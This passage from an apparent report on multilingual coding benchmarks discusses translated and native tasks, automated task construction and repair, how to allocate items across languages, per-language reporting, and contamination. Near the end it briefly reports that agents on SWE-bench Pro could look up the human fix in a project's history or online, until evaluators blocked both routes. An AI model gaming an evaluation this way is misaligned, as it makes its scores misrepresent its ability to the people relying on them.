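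Concurrent programs can fail in ways that sequential programs don't. Parts of a program can wait for one another forever (a deadlock), or the result can depend on which part finishes first (a race condition). Huang, Mahmud and Pasareanu (2026), in *CONCUR*, built a separate benchmark for concurrent code because tests of sequential code can't reveal these faults.

Tests of Rust's ownership rules have a similar problem. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program that uses data after handing it over. Short functions on simple lists involve these rules, but rarely in the ways that make large Rust programs difficult to write.

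A translated problem can also be unnatural in its new language. *SwiftEval* (2025) describes a set of translated problems in which 27% use AnyHashable as a function's input type, a catch-all that bypasses Swift's type checks. Translated knowledge tests have a similar weakness, because translating a question about American law into Swahili doesn't change its subject.

Translating a benchmark doesn't remove contamination either. Cassano and colleagues argue that contamination had little effect on their results, because Codex did as well in some newly translated languages as in Python. But a model that had memorised a Python solution might have rewritten it in JavaScript.

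### Building tests from real projects

Tests taken from projects originally written in a language are more likely to include that language's own features. *POLYCODEEVAL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,590 tasks from 58 open-source projects in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++. The model writes one function in 2,324 tasks, a whole file in 150, and a whole project in the other 116. It writes each project twice, once from a description alone and once with a skeleton of the project's files and interfaces. The best methods got 71.7% of the functions, 76.7% of the files and 31.0% of the projects entirely right.

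Yang and colleagues measured the line coverage of the projects' existing tests, which is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Only 27 of the 58 projects exceeded 85%. The average for Java was 31.3%, so a model could have written many Java functions badly without failing a test. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more tests, which brought every project above 85%.

That was a clear improvement, but line coverage measures only whether a line ran, not whether a test would detect a mistake in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the task descriptions and was one of the models compared, which may have given it an advantage.

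A benchmark can add languages and still be unbalanced. The table shows the function tasks and the results for GPT-5.4 paired with a tool that retrieves relevant code from the project, which was the best combination overall.

| Language | Function tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 836 | 78.5% |
| JavaScript | 538 | 77.3% |
| Go | 464 | 72.2% |
| Python | 252 | 42.1% |
| Java | 234 | 65.4% |

The overall score of 71.7% gives C++ more than three times the weight of Python. With equal weights the score would be 67.1%, and with the invented company's weights it would be 60.9%. A company that mostly writes Python would therefore still get too high an estimate, this time because the benchmark has too little Python. The low Python score is also only weak evidence that the model is bad at Python, because the Python tasks come from different projects.

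SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has a different mix of languages. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and published 731 of them. The public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate as Django does in SWE-bench Verified. But the public tasks come from only 11 projects, fewer than three per language on average, so a score for Go may reflect a couple of projects as much as the language itself.

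Results from native benchmarks also differ on which languages are hard. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports that 2025 models generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. In *LoLBench* (2026), a test of large additions to existing software, models did worst in Java, and Go was also among the three worst of six languages. In another 2026 benchmark, described below, the top score in Java was higher than in any of the other five languages. These benchmarks differ in their projects, models and kinds of task, so none of them can show that one language is harder for models than another. Translated problems are better for that comparison, though native ones better predict how a model will do on real work in one language.

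### Building tasks automatically

Getting a project to run is one of the slowest parts of building native tests. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes running tests in Python as trivial compared with Rust or C++, where compiling a program or linking it with its libraries can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's reasoning.

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that installs what a project needs, compiles it, runs its tests and writes a program to read the results. They started with 8,100 candidate tasks in six language groups. A language model rejected those with unreliable descriptions, the agent tried to build the rest, and a final check kept only tasks with a test that failed before the human fix and passed after it. That left 1,077 tasks, more than three times as many as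 in SWE-bench Multilingual. Top scores by language ranged from 37.5% for Rust to 50.0% for Java.

Each attempt to set up a task cost about $1.70 in model fees. About a third of the attempts succeeded, so each finished task cost roughly $5, not counting computers or staff.

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, mainly to produce training data. They started with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. They kept a task only if three language models agreed that its description was clear enough and its tests gave the same results in three runs.

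These checks missed many faults. Two of the four Nebius researchers behind that pipeline later helped to examine it. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to review 364 tasks built with the older method, and the model found a problem in 328. The most common faults were tests that required undocumented details and tests that left too much unchecked. The true share of faulty tasks may be lower, because a stricter version of this review, with three models, rejected half of the tasks that a human audit found acceptable.

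Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired faulty tasks instead of discarding them, since less common languages have few to spare. In their method, one model attempts a task. A second model uses the attempt, the tests and the human fix to determine whether a failure came from the attempt or from the task itself. A third model then corrects the tests or adds to the description. The cycle repeats until three different judges accept the task. This produced 202 tasks in 13 languages, including Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and R. The older method would have kept only 68 of them.

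The repairs raised the pass rate from 29.1% to 67.2% on 63 tasks whose descriptions stayed the same. Dobrovolskii and colleagues measured this by taking solutions that Claude Opus 5.5 had already written and running them against both the old and new tests. Without the repairs, someone could easily have mistaken the effect of faulty tests for the model's weakness in less common languages.

Some of the rise could come from new tests that are too lenient. Two engineers audited 65 tasks from various stages of the process, and the three judges caught 49 of the 51 that the engineers considered faulty. But the engineers often disagreed at first, and nobody has independently audited the final 202 tasks.

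### Deciding how many items each language gets

Suppose the invented company can add 1,000 items. Its target weights (*w*) are 0.40 for Python, 0.35 for JavaScript, 0.15 for Java and 0.10 for Go. Each language adds $w^2\sigma^2/n$ to the weighted score's squared standard error, where *n* is the language's number of items and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the spread of their scores at a pass rate of *p*. The spread is largest when the model solves half the items and zero when it solves all or none.

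One more item in a language lowers the squared error by about $w^2\sigma^2/n^2$. If this gain is larger in Go than in Python, swapping a Python item for a Go item makes the score more precise. At the best split the gains are equal, which happens when each language's number of items is proportional to its weight times its spread:

$$n_i = N\,\frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

*N* is the total number of items. Statisticians call this split Neyman allocation. The table compares it with two simpler splits, using the pass rates from the original example (90%, 80%, 75% and 60%). Standard errors are in percentage points.

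| Split | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | Error of weighted score | Error of Go score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times spread | 321 | 374 | 174 | 131 | 1.18 | 4.3 |
| Weight only | 400 | 350 | 150 | 100 | 1.20 | 4.9 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1.27 | 3.1 |

All three splits are far better than the original collection, which had a standard error of about 2.1 points for the tested languages and no result for Go, and they differ little from each other. The rule gives the most precise average, but equal numbers are almost as good and make the Go score much more precise. Equal numbers are a sensible default if some readers care about only one language, as long as the overall score still uses the target weights.

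The rule also requires guessing the pass rates before anyone has run the test. Rough guesses are usually good enough, because the spread stays between 0.46 and 0.50 for any pass rate from 30% to 70%. Guesses near 100% are riskier. A builder who wrongly expects models to solve 98% of Go tasks would include very few of them and might not discover the mistake. Pass rates also differ between models, so no split is ideal for all of them.

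Benchmark builders can most easily control how many problems each language gets when they generate the problems. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) uses a language model to write problems and spreads them fairly evenly over 20 languages. When tasks come from native projects, the supply of good ones may limit how many each language gets. Dobrovolskii and colleagues ended up with 27 tasks in Julia but only 12 each in Erlang and Kotlin.

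### Reporting scores by language

An evaluator who can't add any items can still describe the existing ones better. For the company's original collection, a useful report would look like this:

| Language | Items | Pass rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 900 | 90% | 88–92% |
| JavaScript | 60 | 80% | 68–88% |
| Java | 40 | 75% | 60–86% |
| Go | 0 | Not tested | 0–100% |

The report should also state the collection's scope, such as "short functions in Python, JavaScript and Java", so that the Go team can see that the collection doesn't test Go. Someone with different target weights can then calculate a different average, with lower and upper bounds to account for untested languages.

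The number of items matters because a percentage can be based on very few of them. *LoLBench* has just two C# tasks. Some agents solved both, and 20 of the 28 solved neither. A table that gave only "100%" for C# would make the successful agents look far more reliable than two tasks can show.

Current leaderboards do parts of this. SWE-bench lists the number of tasks per language in SWE-bench Multilingual, from 12 in C++ to 44 in Ruby. The leaderboard beside that list reports the overall share of tasks solved. Scale AI gives a 95% margin of error for each overall score on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic publishes separate scores for human languages on its multilingual support page.

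Even a plain statement of a benchmark's scope can become inaccurate when someone copies it. LLM Reference lists Java, C++ and Rust among the languages of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, but CAIS lists none of those three. A Java team that relied on LLM Reference would think it had direct evidence of how models perform on Java.

*Longtail-SWE* comes closest to a full report. It has a table of nine models' pass rates in each of the 13 languages, with the number of tasks, and a warning that the differences reflect these particular tasks, not how hard the languages are. Opus 5.5, for example, scored 66.7% on 16 F# tasks and 100% on 12 Erlang tasks. The table omits the margins of error, which would be wide. A model that could solve only 78% of such Erlang tasks would still have about a one in 20 chance of solving all 12.

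The margin beside the overall score is also easy to misread, because it measures only how much the score changes when the model attempts the same tasks again. For Opus 5.5 it is about 1.2 points. If the 202 tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks, the published results imply a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is closer to what a company choosing a model needs to know.

### Cost, long lists and training to the test

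The most obvious objection to broader tests is cost. Automation has made tasks cheap to produce, and Badertdinov and colleagues estimate that setting up nearly 22,000 projects cost only about $1,900 in model fees. Computing and checking cost more. Their pipeline also needed about 26,400 hours of computing jobs, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues' repairs took four rounds per task on average. Running the tests is a further expense for every new model. CAIS's version of SWE-bench Pro needs 2.3 terabytes of stored software environments and allows up to 100 minutes per task. A small team may reasonably decide it can't afford this. Reporting results by language is much cheaper, because it mostly requires labels for items the team has already run.

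A collection can give a useful average without testing every variant, even though the list of variants never ends. Cao and colleagues found 67 programming languages in code benchmarks, and each could be divided further by kind of project or type of work. But a language with 1% of the weight can change the average by at most one point, so a builder can stop adding languages when the untested ones have too little weight to affect the decision. If the untested languages together still have a lot of weight, the builder can treat them as one group and draw tasks from it at random. This would give a fair estimate for the group as a whole, but a team that works only in Haskell would still need its own test. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) provides such a test for Rust teams, with 500 tasks from 34 projects.

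The most serious objection is that developers will train models to do well on the new tests. This isn't always bad, because if a Go benchmark leads developers to include more Go in training, models may really get better at Go. Orlanski and colleagues trained models on the usual mix of public code and on a more even mix. Compared with the usual mix, the more even mix produced pass rates 66% higher in seven less common languages, including Rust and Haskell, and 13% lower in seven common ones. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the experiment shows that changing the training data can produce a real improvement.

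Models may learn the test's items instead of the language. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 43.6% in September 2025 to 93.0% in November 2026, when LLM Reference listed that result for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the rise probably reflects better models, but scores on public tasks alone can't show how much. CAIS also found that agents could look up the human fix in a project's history or online, so it had to block both routes.

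New items help separate the two explanations. Dobrovolskii and colleagues' pipeline can collect tasks that date from after a model's training ended. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 problems in five languages. People wrote the problems specially for it so that no existing fix could be in the training data. If the problems are evenly spread, there are only about 23 per language.

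Builders can also keep tasks private. Deng and colleagues held back 858 tasks to check for overfitting to the public set, and made another 276 from the code of 18 private projects, which they bought from start-ups. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks but 9.1% of the start-ups' tasks. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but the start-ups' tasks could also be harder, and outsiders can't inspect the private code to check.
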